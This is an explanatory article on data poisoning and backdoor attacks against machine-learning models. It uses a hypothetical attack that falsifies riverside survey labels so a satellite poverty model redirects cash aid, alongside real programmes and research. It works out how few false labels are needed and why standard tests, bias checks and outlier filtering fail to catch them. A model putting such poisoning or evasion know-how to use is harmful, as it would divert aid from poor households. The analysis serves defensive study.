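# Backdoors planted through poisoned training data: the example of a satellite model that directs cash transfers

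## How satellite images and survey labels decide who receives cash

In machine learning, a backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output whenever a certain feature, called the trigger, appears in the input, and leaves its other outputs nearly unchanged. The trigger may be a small patch stamped on a photograph, an odd phrase in a sentence, or something already in the picture, such as a river. Attackers can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means deliberately altering the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that writes signatures for detecting computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, language models and models of medical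 and financial records.

Some governments use machine learning to decide where aid money goes. A model estimates from satellite images how poor each district is, and officials send cash to the districts it ranks poorest. If someone with access to the training data recorded riverside households as severely poor, the model might learn to associate rivers with poverty, and money would go to places on rivers. This attack is hypothetical, but researchers have described one of the programmes it would exploit, in Togo, in enough detail to trace the process from household interview to payment.

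### Learning from labelled examples

A satellite poverty model is a mathematical function that estimates from an image how well off the people in that place are. Engineers don't write its rules by hand but train it on a set of images, each with a label giving the answer the model should produce. These labels are wealth or poverty scores from in-person interviews. The function contains adjustable numbers, a few thousand in simple models and millions in neural networks, and training adjusts them until the predictions are close to the labels. This is called supervised learning. Predicting a value on a continuous scale, such as a wealth score, is called regression, while predicting a category, such as "ship" or "road", is called classification.

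"Close" needs a definition, which engineers call the loss. For wealth scores the usual loss is the mean squared error. With n training images, a label yᵢ for image i and a prediction ŷᵢ, it is

loss = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

A prediction that misses by 2 points adds 4 to the sum, and one that misses by 10 adds 100, so large misses influence training the most. The same formula applies whether a label is correct or false.

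A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce its training labels and still fail in new places. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and test the model on them. Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, trained on a random 75% of the regions in each country they studied and tested on the remaining 25%. The common score is R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. It is 0 for a model that predicts the average everywhere and 1 for a perfect one. This test can miss poisoning because a random split takes the training and test data from the same file. If labels in that file are false in a consistent way, the test data contain the same falsehood, and a model that has learned it will score well.

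### What an attacker might want from poisoned data

An attacker who poisons training data adds false examples or changes existing ones. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks by their aim. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on everything until it is useless. In an early demonstration, researchers trained a spam filter on messages labeled as spam that they had filled with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to flag legitimate mail. Such broad damage shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, so developers can usually detect it.

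Targeted poisoning causes errors on a few chosen inputs, such as one village in a poverty map. An attacker who can change labels can do this crudely but effectively by adding several examples with the wrong answer, which the model then learns. Backdoor poisoning instead teaches the model to give the wrong answer for any input that contains a trigger, including places nobody considered during training. Accuracy on inputs without the trigger hardly changes.

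The taxonomy also describes subpopulation poisoning, which is similar to what a river trigger would do. The attacker picks a group that shares some features and flips the labels on some of its examples, and the errors then spread to the rest of the group. This takes little knowledge of the model, and the number of false examples needed grows with the size of the group. The taxonomy cites an impossibility result for defenses against this kind of attack and calls targeted poisoning in general "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

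Evasion, by contrast, happens after training, when the attacker leaves the model alone and alters the input. Researchers have made image classifiers classify stop signs as speed-limit signs this way. A village that covered its metal roofs with thatch before a satellite passed over would be attempting evasion. Backdoors usually require altering the input too, because the attacker has to add the trigger when the model is in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. If the trigger is a river, the attacker doesn't need to control the test data, because the river is already in the image.

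Poisoning is hard in practice because the attacker must reach the training process. The documented cases in the taxonomy are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; Google's Gmail spam filter; and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from whatever outsiders sent them. Poverty models instead learn from survey files that change every few years, so an attacker would have to go through the people and organisations that produce those files.

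### From an interview to a wealth map

Many poverty maps begin with the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded. It has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984, according to Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Poverty Mapping*. Interviewers ask households what they own. Researchers turn the answers into a score, often the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them, including a television, a car, a flush toilet and three or more rooms.

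The scores are then averaged over a survey cluster, roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, in which the interviewers typically visit 20 to 30 households. Each cluster gives one label for one satellite image. The location is approximate, because the DHS shifts the published coordinates by up to 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, pair each label with a series of images of a square 6.72 km on a side, at 30 metres per pixel, along with coarser images of lights at night. An ordinary house is smaller than a pixel, but the model can pick up the pattern of roads, fields, water and settlement around a village, from which it predicts the village's average score.

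Once the model is trained, researchers run it on places no interviewer has visited. Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, describe the same method across the field. Researchers match images, or sometimes phone or social media data, to a survey measure of wealth, train a model on the matched data, and use it to predict wealth where surveys are missing.

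Little of the training data is labelled. *SustainBench* (2021), a public collection of benchmark datasets, merges interviews with 2,079,036 households into 86,936 clusters across 48 countries, and each cluster provides one label. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports that PovertyMap, a benchmark many machine-learning researchers use, has 19,669 labelled images from 23 African countries. A single national survey in the study by Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock covers between 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has altered, and with datasets this small, a rate of one per cent means altering only 197 labels in PovertyMap or ten in a national survey with 1,000 clusters.

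Labels are scarce because surveys are expensive. Tan and colleagues put the cost of one country's annual survey at US$1.5 million to US$2 million. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2026) think new DHS data are unlikely after the 2025 cuts to USAID. If they are right, mapmakers will rely on the old files, and any faults in them, for longer.

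### How Togo chose whom to pay

Togo's government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language) in April 2020, when its Covid-19 lockdown stopped many people from working. Beneficiaries registered by phone and received about US$10 every two weeks as mobile money. In the first phase, the government used the voter register to identify informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital. It paid about 510,000 people in this phase and did not use a satellite model.

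Togo's government and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, turned to machine learning when they set out to reach the rural poor. The country had no register of household incomes, and its last census, in 2011, had not asked about wealth. Its household surveys could support estimates for the country or its large regions but not for cantons, the smallest administrative units, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers in Togo* explains. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) worked with the government to build a system that selected places using satellite data and people using phone data, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

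To choose the places, the team used existing public estimates of relative wealth for every 2.4 km square of Togo. A deep-learning model trained on DHS surveys from neighbouring countries had produced these estimates from satellite images. The team averaged the squares within each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people, and ranked all 397 cantons. The 100 poorest became eligible. The government chose that number to focus on the poorest villages without concentrating too much on particular regions. People registered to vote in any other canton could not qualify, however poor they were.

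To check the ranking, the team compared the canton averages with consumption measured in a 2018–2019 survey and found a correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement. This correlation is moderate, and it is uncertain because the survey was not designed to represent cantons. For poisoning, the origin of the labels matters more than the ranking's accuracy. Togo's map relied on interviews in other countries, so a false label in a neighbour's survey could have redirected money within Togo even if no Togolese official had handled the file.

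To estimate individuals' consumption, the team surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone in September 2020. A forty-minute call is too short to measure what a household consumes, so they used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from a dozen facts about assets and family. They then trained a second model to predict that estimate from hundreds of statistics on each subscriber's calls, texts, data use and mobile payments. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the formula's estimates. The formula, which supplied the training labels, accounted for only about 48% of the variation in measured consumption.

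The budget covered the poorest 29% of registrants in the eligible cantons. Judged against the proxy, the phone model missed 53% of the people who belonged in that group. That is poor in absolute terms, but the other methods open to the government would have missed between 59% and 78%, and random selection about 70%. Many eligible people never reached the scoring stage. Only about 40% tried to register, and 72% of those eventually succeeded.

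J-PAL, a research network whose affiliates worked on the project, reports in *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* that the phone model first identified 57,000 recipients and that the rural phase went on to enrol more than 138,500. Across all its phases, Novissi paid a total of about US$32 million to about 820,000 people. Recipients reported better food security and mental health, which suggests what a household loses when a model does not select it.

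### Phones, surveys and neighbours compared

For Togo, the researchers could compare the phone model with a proxy means test of each household only in a simulation based on the 2018–2019 survey, in which the proxy means test was more accurate. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in a working programme in Cox's Bazar, a district of southern Bangladesh. They took a census of about 106,000 households in 201 villages and measured consumption in detail for 5,006 of them. In each of 180 neighbourhoods, they asked a group of 12 to 25 residents to name the poorest fifth of households. All four mobile operators supplied the phone records of households that had consented. GiveDirectly then paid 22,000 households 30,000 taka (roughly US$300) each.

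The proxy means test, which used 45 facts about each household, identified the poor most accurately. The phone model was considerably less accurate, and the neighbours' rankings were the least accurate. But a proxy means test costs more because someone has to visit every household, while a phone model can score another million people for very little money. When the budget is small relative to the number of households to screen, the phone model does more good overall. The team estimates that this holds for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. They also concede that their proxy means test is a best case, without the compromises a real programme would make.

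The proxy means test and the phone model both learned from the same consumption interviews, so choosing one over the other would not avoid a false label in that data. The neighbours' rankings did not depend on the interviews.

Programmes like these have spread. In Nigeria, according to J-PAL, high-resolution poverty maps guided emergency transfers to one million recipients, and researchers have now produced wealth estimates for all 135 low- and middle-income countries. Tan and colleagues argue that a map's effective resolution is the scale at which its predictions stay accurate and meaningful, which the sharpness of the input images does not determine. They are cautious about how much detail the maps hold and see them as a complement to surveys, not a replacement.

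### Where people handle the labels

Many people handle survey data before it becomes a training label, starting with the interviewers. For Togo's 2018–2019 survey, interviewers visited 12 households in each of 540 areas, spent about three hours with each household, and entered its answers and coordinates on a tablet. One dishonest interviewer could falsify the data for a whole area. Falsifying a single household's data has much less effect because each label is an average across a cluster of households. In a cluster of 25, cutting one household's score by 40 points lowers the label by 1.6 points.

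Data cleaners then drop interviews that look unreliable and fill in missing values. In Togo, the researchers removed low-quality phone interviews and replaced missing answers with averages. For the DHS, a contractor, the consulting firm ICF, has done much of the processing. At this stage a person can alter the records of many households with one line of code.

The DHS computes its wealth index separately for each survey, so researchers who want to compare countries have to rework the scores again. *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020) got unsatisfactory results when predicting that index across borders, and rebuilt the labels for 25 countries as International Wealth Index scores, which apply the same weights to 12 common assets and asset categories in every country. The new scores correlated with the old ones at between 0.93 and 0.99. The step is sound and necessary,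 but it makes the training labels different from the numbers the survey office published, so a discrepancy between the two would not be surprising.

The last stage is the merged public datasets, such as *SustainBench*, which other teams download as finished files. Each cluster is now a single row with a single score, so an attacker can change a village's label with one edit, and every model trained on that copy learns from the changed label. Of all the stages, this one offers the most effect for the least work if the attacker can replace the file that others download. Anyone who checked the label against the original interviews would find the change.

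### How the maps go wrong without an attacker

Even without poisoned data, wealth maps make large errors, and some of these errors come from the difference between town and country. In the ten countries that Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock studied, predicted and measured wealth had average rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 over whole countries. The range was 0.51 to 0.74 among urban areas alone and 0.40 to 0.82 among rural areas alone. Much of the national accuracy seems to come from distinguishing built-up places, which tend to be richer, from the countryside. Because of this problem, *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes PovertyMap, also scores models on whichever of the two groups has the worse result.

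The effect on aid is modest across a whole country but larger within parts of it. In simulations of a programme for the poorest 20% of regions, between 54% and 71% of the regions selected with the map were the right ones. When the programme covered only rural areas, the range was 38% to 73%. In eight of the ten countries, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than survey data would have given them. In the Philippines and the United States they received 2 to 3 points more, apparently because the model rated urban neighbourhoods as rich and so missed some of the urban poor.

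That last error looks much like a backdoor, though nobody planted it. Built-up land correlates with wealth in the training data, and the model relies on this visible feature even where that correlation fails. Someone who altered the labels so that rivers correlated with poverty would be using the same mechanism.

Predictions also drift towards the average because the model is trained to minimise squared error. When an image is compatible with several levels of wealth, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of those levels, so predictions vary less than true wealth does. For an ideal model, whose prediction ŷ is the average of true wealth y over all places that look alike, regressing ŷ on y gives a slope of Var(ŷ)/Var(y), where Var is the variance. This ratio equals R², so an R² of 0.75 implies a slope of about 0.75.

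Across about 69,000 African clusters, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud found an average slope of 0.79 between true and predicted wealth scores, with R² between 0.74 and 0.76. The average wealth score on the continent is about 32. If predictions are right on average, a slope of 0.79 puts a village with a true score of 10 at about 15, and a neighbourhood with a true score of 70 at about 62. The poorest places therefore look less poor than they are, which is a problem for a map meant to find them. A different loss function raised the slope to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

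The errors for individual places are larger still. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues used roughly 70,000 clusters from 38 countries and reached an R² of 0.75, near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 reported in eight recent papers. Even so, the range needed to contain the true score 90% of the time had a median width of 28.7 points out of 100. A range of that width centred on the average score runs from 18.1, where households have basic floors and few durable goods, to 46.8, where they have televisions and refrigerators.

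With the poverty line set at 20 points, the model's single best guesses placed 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it. The team concludes that nobody should allocate aid from such guesses alone, and proposes sending surveyors wherever the model is unsure. These errors would also help an attacker hide, because a few dozen villages wrongly scored as poor would not stand out in a map that already misplaces about one neighbourhood in six.

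## Riverside households mislabelled as severely poor

In a hypothetical country, the government pays cash to households in places where a satellite model predicts a wealth score below 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. The model learned from 2,000 survey clusters, 100 of which (5%) lie beside a river. These riverside clusters are moderately well off, with a true average score of 45. Someone with access to the training file changes the scores of some of them to 10, which means severe poverty, and leaves all the images and other labels unchanged.

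The country and its numbers are invented, but the numbers are realistic in size. The survey is about as large as a typical national survey, and the cut-off is close to the poverty line of 20 that Pettersson and colleagues used. The calculations below assume that the imaginary model has a typical error of 12 points. The width of the ranges in the Pettersson study would correspond to a typical error of about 9 points if errors followed a bell curve, so the imaginary model is somewhat less accurate than a good real one.

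### What the model learns from the false labels

The attack works only if the model can detect rivers. *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping* (2015) describes a network trained to predict night-time lights from satellite images, as a step towards predicting poverty. The researchers looked at the 25 images that most strongly activated each of the network's filters, or pattern detectors. Many filters responded to recognisable things such as water, roads, farmland and urban areas, although nobody had labelled them. A poverty model could plausibly learn to detect rivers the same way, if they are wide enough to show in the images.

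Take the simplest case, in which the model gives every riverside place the same prediction, c. Let q be the share of riverside labels that the attacker has changed, and suppose the attacker chose those clusters at random, so that the honest ones still average 45. The mean squared error over the riverside clusters is

q × (10 − c)² + (1 − q) × [average of (y − c)²]

where y stands for the true scores of the clusters with honest labels. Training adjusts c to make this as small as possible. The minimum lies where the slope with respect to c is zero:

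−2q(10 − c) − 2(1 − q)(45 − c) = 0

Solving for c gives

c = (1 − q) × 45 + q × 10 = 45 − 35q

The prediction is the average of all the riverside labels, true and false. It drops below 25 when q exceeds 20/35, or about 0.57.

| Share of riverside labels changed (q) | False labels | Share of all labels | Prediction | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 45 | No |
| 0.3 | 30 | 1.5% | 34.5 | No |
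| 0.57 | 57 | 2.85% | 25.05 | No |
| 0.58 | 58 | 2.9% | 24.7 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 80 | 4% | 17 | Yes |

The poisoning rate for the whole dataset is a poor guide to the danger, because the formula does not include the dataset's size. With 20,000 clusters and the same 100 beside rivers, 80 false labels would be only 0.4% of the data, but the prediction would still be 17. If half of the original 2,000 clusters were beside rivers, the same 80 labels would lower the prediction only to 42.2.

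*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) counts false examples relative to the size of the group under attack. Its attacker is weaker than the riverside attacker because it can add examples to the training set but cannot alter existing ones. Under that restriction, the riverside attacker would have to invent 134 poor riverside clusters to bring the average below 25, and 400 to bring it down to 17. Changing existing labels takes far less work because each change also removes a true label.

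That study's experiments suggest that real networks roughly follow the arithmetic. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 126 mislabelled examples produced a 74% error rate on one group of similar images. In the most damaging attacks of this kind, accuracy on all other images fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average. But some groups were hard to attack, and none fell to zero accuracy even with two false examples for every genuine one.

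A real image also contains roads, roofs and fields. If an honestly trained model would give a riverside place a score of m, a sufficiently flexible model trained on the poisoned file predicts (1 − q)m + 10q. At q = 0.8, a riverside town with an honest score of 60 gets 20 and qualifies, and only places with honest scores above 85 stay over the line. At q = 0.58, roughly half of riverside places stay over it, those with honest scores above about 46. A simple linear model can only subtract the same amount from every riverside place, 28 points at q = 0.8, so places with honest scores above 53 would remain unpaid. An attacker who wants most of the riverbank to qualify would poison many more than the minimum of 58 labels.

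The prediction also depends on the loss function. Pettersson and colleagues use the median of the range of plausible scores as their best guess, whereas a model trained with squared error predicts the average. With the median, the riverside prediction drops abruptly to 10 once more than half the labels are false. Below half, it changes little. At q = 0.3 it would be about 38, if true riverside scores have a standard deviation of 12.

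### Why the test scores look normal

Suppose the attacker changes 80 labels and the model predicts 17 for every riverside place. Its root-mean-square error elsewhere is still 12 points. Riverside places make up 5% of the held-out data, and their true scores again have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 12.

If the held-out labels are correct, the riverside predictions are 28 points too low on average. Their mean squared error is 12² + 28² = 928, compared with 144 elsewhere. The overall error is

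√(0.95 × 144 + 0.05 × 928) = √183.2 ≈ 13.5

Usually, though, the held-out data come from the same file. In that case 80% of the riverside test labels are also 10, only 7 points from the prediction. Their squared error is 49, and the riverside average is 0.8 × 49 + 0.2 × 928 = 224.8. The overall error becomes

√(0.95 × 144 + 0.05 × 224.8) = √148.0 ≈ 12.2

With 500 held-out clusters, chance alone would move the root-mean-square error by about 0.4 points between random splits, so nobody could notice the rise of 0.2 on poisoned labels. Even the error of 13.5 on correct labels would alarm only a developer who knew that a model trained on clean data scored 12. If true scores across the country have a standard deviation of 24, R² is 0.75 for the clean model. For the poisoned model, it is 0.68 on correct labels and within about 0.01 of 0.75 on poisoned ones. All of these values are within the range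 that published models reach.

A developer who suspected a problem near rivers could calculate the error for riverside places alone. With correct labels, the error would be 30.5 points, an obvious failure. With poisoned labels, it would be 15, and the average signed error would be zero, because 17 is the average of the false and true labels. Aiken and colleagues used average signed error to look for bias between urban and rural areas. They also tried to correct bias by shifting each group's predictions until their average matched the average of the group's training labels. This helped in several countries, where the labels were sound. In riverside places, the same correction would keep the prediction at 17, and if a model had failed to learn the false rule, the correction would lower its predictions to 17.

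Deleting the training examples that the model fits worst could make the problem worse. The false labels are 7 points from the prediction and the correct ones are 28 points away on average, so the correct records look like the errors. Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data with three groups of 20 data points, adding 30 false ones to attack one group. A filter called TRIM, which repeatedly discards the examples with the largest errors, treated the genuine data points as the attack and strengthened the false rule.

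### Where the money goes

Say the country has 100,000 households, 5,000 of them by the river, and a budget of $1 million. Officials pay $100 each to 10,000 households, starting with the lowest predicted scores. With a model trained on unpoisoned labels, the money runs out at a score of 25, and 500 of the recipients live by the river. Suppose 4,500 riverside households qualify under the poisoned model. The other 500 still get high scores, perhaps because the river channel near them is too narrow to show in the image or the signs of wealth are very strong.

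The budget is unchanged, so the 4,000 new riverside recipients displace 4,000 poorer households elsewhere, which lose a total of $400,000. The riverside share of recipients rises from 5% to 45%. The 80 false labels redirect an average of $5,000 each. By comparison, the unplanned errors between town and country moved only a few percentage points of the aid.

These figures assume that riverside scores stay below the cut-off, but as riverside households enter the list, the money runs out sooner and the cut-off falls below 25. A riverside score of 17 is low enough for all of these households to be paid only if no more than 5,500 households elsewhere score under 17. If 7,000 did, officials would pay those first and have money left for 3,000 riverside households. The attacker could avoid this by recording 0 instead of 10, lowering the riverside prediction to 9, but a village where nobody owns any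 listed asset is more likely to make a data cleaner suspicious.

Households just below the old cut-off lose their payments, since the very poorest still come first. They would have no obvious way to find out why, because their own survey records, if they have any, are correct. If the government instead paid every household below 25 regardless of cost, nobody would lose a payment, but the attack would add $400,000 to the bill, which a finance ministry would be more likely to investigate.

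### Who would gain

A single riverside household gains $100, which is hardly enough to justify tampering with a national survey. The attack makes more sense for someone who benefits from payments to the whole group, such as a politician whose voters live along the river or a middleman who takes a cut. A middleman who kept a fifth of each new payment would collect $80,000.

Colombia had a real case of falsified poverty scores, though it involved no machine learning. Its Census of the Poor gave each family a score from 0 to 100, and urban families at 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipalities ran the interviews and processed the answers. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records for about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. The central government released the scoring formula to local officials in 1997, and from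 1998 many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it.

About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same place and month, and 97% of them scored below the eligibility threshold of 47. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people on a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods, yet all had a score of 31, and every record listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. The break in scores at the threshold was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, which is consistent with incumbents trading eligibility for votes but does not prove that they won votes this way.

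Most of the manipulation in Colombia changed the recorded answers, so most scores still matched when Camacho and Conover recalculated them from those answers. Changing the answers would also hide the riverside attack from anyone who recomputed the labels. But with 25 households in each of 80 clusters, the attacker would have to alter 2,000 interviews convincingly, which is much more work than typing 80 new scores. A false score in Colombia benefited the family it described, whereas a false training label can bring money to villages that no interviewer visited.

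People inside an aid organisation can profit more directly. According to GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), some of its staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo diverted just under $1.2 million in 2022. They registered SIM cards in recipients' names, kept those cards, and put different ones in the recipients' phones. About 1,900 families lost their first five months of payments. The conspirators had recruited colleagues in every layer of the controls, including the audit team and the call centre meant to hear complaints. They also chose remote villages where people were unlikely to complain. That fraud did not involve tampering with the choice of recipients. But households that never expected to qualify would have even less reason to complain about a missing payment, so an insider able to steal payments would have a motive to direct those payments to such households.

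### A backdoor or a planted bias?

The river attack fits the broad definition of a backdoor, but it also fits the description of a planted bias. Researchers disagree about whether "backdoor" should cover triggers that the attacker cannot place at will.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that there is no general way to separate a backdoor from an ordinary feature. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, which covers both a stamped red square and a river. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The resulting model was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Each training image was plausible and correctly labelled, so it is unclear what a detector should flag. They also showed that an attacker sometimes doesn't need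 to poison the data, because models trained on the unaltered ImageNet collection already tend to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a small tennis ball to a photograph.

They conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack. If floods keep a country's riverside villages poor, an unpoisoned model would also predict low scores beside rivers, and its internal workings might look the same as those of the poisoned model. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out how poor the villages really are.

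Other researchers define backdoors more narrowly. In their taxonomy for NIST, the US standards institute, Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on subpopulations under targeted poisoning, separately from backdoors. Jagielski and colleagues draw the same distinction, because their attack works on unmodified natural inputs. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) discusses an earlier attack in which the trigger was a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light in one street scene. It argues that this was not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker could not add the trigger to an image of their choice. On that view, the model's tendency to label riverside households as severely poor is a planted bias rather than a traditional backdoor.

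The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice whether the attacker controls the trigger. If the river alone triggers the "severely poor" label, everyone who lives beside it benefits, including the attacker's rivals. The attacker cannot switch the effect off for one village or extend it to a favoured village in the hills. Anyone who discovered the rule could exploit it by registering at a riverside address. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) makes a similar contrast for a more powerful attacker, who trains the model. Anyone may be able to exploit a model's natural weaknesses, but its backdoors require a secret key that only the attacker and their associates hold.

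The riverside attacker could gain more control over the backdoor by combining the river with a rare mark. Suppose that 20 of the 100 riverside images also show a large pale rectangle of cleared ground. The attacker records a label of 10 for 16 of these clusters and leaves the other 80 riverside labels unchanged. A model that learns the combination predicts 17 for riverside places with a rectangle and 45 for those without. Honest labels for rectangles away from the river teach it not to lower its prediction for a rectangle alone. To bring money to a particular riverside village, the attacker clears a rectangle nearby before the next satellite image is taken.

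This version requires poisoning only 0.8% of the labels and is harder to catch. Even when measured against correct held-out labels, the overall error would rise only from 12 to about 12.3. Physical triggers have some precedent. The NIST taxonomy describes poisoned face-recognition systems that respond to sunglasses and earrings. A mark would have to be much larger for a satellite with 30-metre pixels to detect it, and people on the ground might notice it and question its purpose.

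Twenty examples may also be too few for the model to learn the combination. If it does not use the rectangles, the 16 false labels only lower the prediction for all riverside places to 39.4, and no new household qualifies. An attacker who can change only labels also needs enough suitable marks in the existing images; otherwise, someone has to edit the images too.

### When the attack fails

The attacker gains little if riverside places are already poor. With a true average of 20, for example, most would already qualify. The richer these places are, the more false labels the attacker needs. For a true riverside average m above the line, the share of riverside labels that are false has to exceed (m − 25)/(m − 10), which is 25% for an average of 30 and 70% for an average of 60. The continental map by Pettersson and colleagues shows some of the highest predicted wealth along the Nile valley,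 so the training data for a model that covers Egypt would include correctly labelled examples of wealthy riverside places, which would counteract the false labels.

Correct riverside labels from other surveys weaken the attack in any case. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* uses the example of an attacker who relabels photographs taken on cloudy days. Any cloudy photographs that keep their correct labels contradict the false rule and make it harder to learn. If a developer added 300 correctly labelled riverside clusters from neighbouring countries, also averaging 45, the attacker's 80 false labels would make up only 20% of the riverside total. The model would then predict 38, unless it could distinguish between the countries.

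Too few riverside clusters cause a different problem. The basic formula gives the same prediction for 8 false labels out of 10 as for 80 out of 100, but engineers often penalise large adjustments so that a model does not rely on patterns with little support. Aiken and colleagues used a method of this kind, ridge regression, which adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the squares of the model's adjustable numbers. Suppose a linear model makes a single adjustment b for rivers, and the labels of n riverside clusters are on average 28 points below what the rest of the image implies. The adjustment that minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of λb² is

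b = −28 × n / (n + λ)

With λ = 20, 100 riverside clusters give an adjustment of −23.3 and a prediction of 21.7, so the attack succeeds. With only 10 clusters, the adjustment is −9.3 and the prediction is 35.7, well above the line, so the attack fails. Its success therefore depends on the number of riverside examples as well as the share that are false.

The survey shifts the published positions of clusters to protect respondents' privacy, which may accidentally hinder the attack. A rural cluster's shift can be larger than the distance from the centre of its image to the edge, so the image of a riverside village may not show the river. Suppose the attacker falsifies 80 of the 100 villages that are truly beside a river, but 30 of the 100 images miss the water, and 30 images of other villages happen to show it. If those other villages also average 45, about 56 of the 100 images with a river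 carry a false label, and the prediction is 25.4, slightly too high for the attack to succeed. An attacker would avoid this problem by choosing clusters from the images instead of from a list of villages.

Finally, other data can outweigh the image. If officials average the satellite score of 17 with a correct household score of 45, the result falls below 25 only when the satellite score has more than about 71% of the weight. Similarly, if officials average scores across a district where everyone's correct score is 45, riverside residents would have to make up more than about 71% of the population to bring the average below 25. In Togo, a false link between rivers and poverty would have had to dominate a whole canton's average, and even then residents would only have become eligible for selection by the phone model.

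## Experiments that change only the labels

The riverside attacker changes the scores but not the satellite images. Researchers call this a clean-image backdoor or a label-only attack. They study it because companies often pay outside contractors to label their images, and a dishonest contractor can enter false labels without being able to alter the images. The experiments use everyday photographs, handwritten digits and faces, so they can show whether a network learns a hidden rule from false labels alone, but not how well a poverty model would learn a rule about rivers.

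Most of these studies report two measures, and an attacker wants both to be high. The attack success rate is how often the model gives the attacker's target label to inputs carrying the trigger, and clean accuracy is how often it labels ordinary inputs correctly.

### Combinations of objects

In 2022 Chen, Lou and colleagues attacked multi-label classifiers, which list everything they detect in a photograph. The trigger in this attack, mentioned earlier, is a combination of objects in a street scene. The attacker falsifies the labels of the training photographs that contain the combination, and the trained model then mislabels new scenes that contain it. This is the label-only attack most like the river example, because nobody edits an image at any stage.

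In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran the attack on two public collections of photographs, VOC07 and VOC12, using every combination of labels that appeared in 4% to 6% of the images. The attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on one collection and 85.2% on the other, with standard deviations of about 14 points, so success depended a good deal on the combination chosen. The attack lowered the models' precision by about 2 points overall and by around 20 points on the targeted combinations, a fall that a developer would notice by checking those combinations separately against correct labels.

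### Cloudy days and corner pixels

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* extends the idea to ordinary classifiers, which give each image one label. In its example of the relabelled cloudy-day photographs, the model may learn to give the false label whenever the sky is cloudy. The paper sets three conditions for a usable feature:

- The share of images with the feature should match the share of labels the attacker can change. If more images have it, some keep honest labels that contradict the rule. If very few have it, the model may memorise them instead of learning the rule.
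- The feature should be simple enough for the network to learn it before some other pattern that fits the false labels.
- A small, barely visible edit should be enough to add the feature to any image.

The experiments use a less natural feature than clouds, which would be hard to add invisibly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers computed a randomly weighted sum of the nine pixel values in the bottom-right corner of each image. They treated the 5% of training images with the highest sums as having the feature and labelled all of them "frog". On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a larger corner and the label "6". They then tested images that had the feature by chance and others they had edited to add it.

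| Images and model | Success when the feature is already there | Success when the attacker adds it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

Before training, both rates would be about 10%, because there are ten classes. The middle column is the relevant one for the river, and on photographs it is well above the other column. The gap widened when the attacker could change fewer labels. With only 2% of labels poisoned, most edited images failed to trigger the backdoor, but images that already had the feature were still likely to trigger it. An attacker who only needs the backdoor to work for places already on rivers can ignore the third condition, which makes the attack easier.

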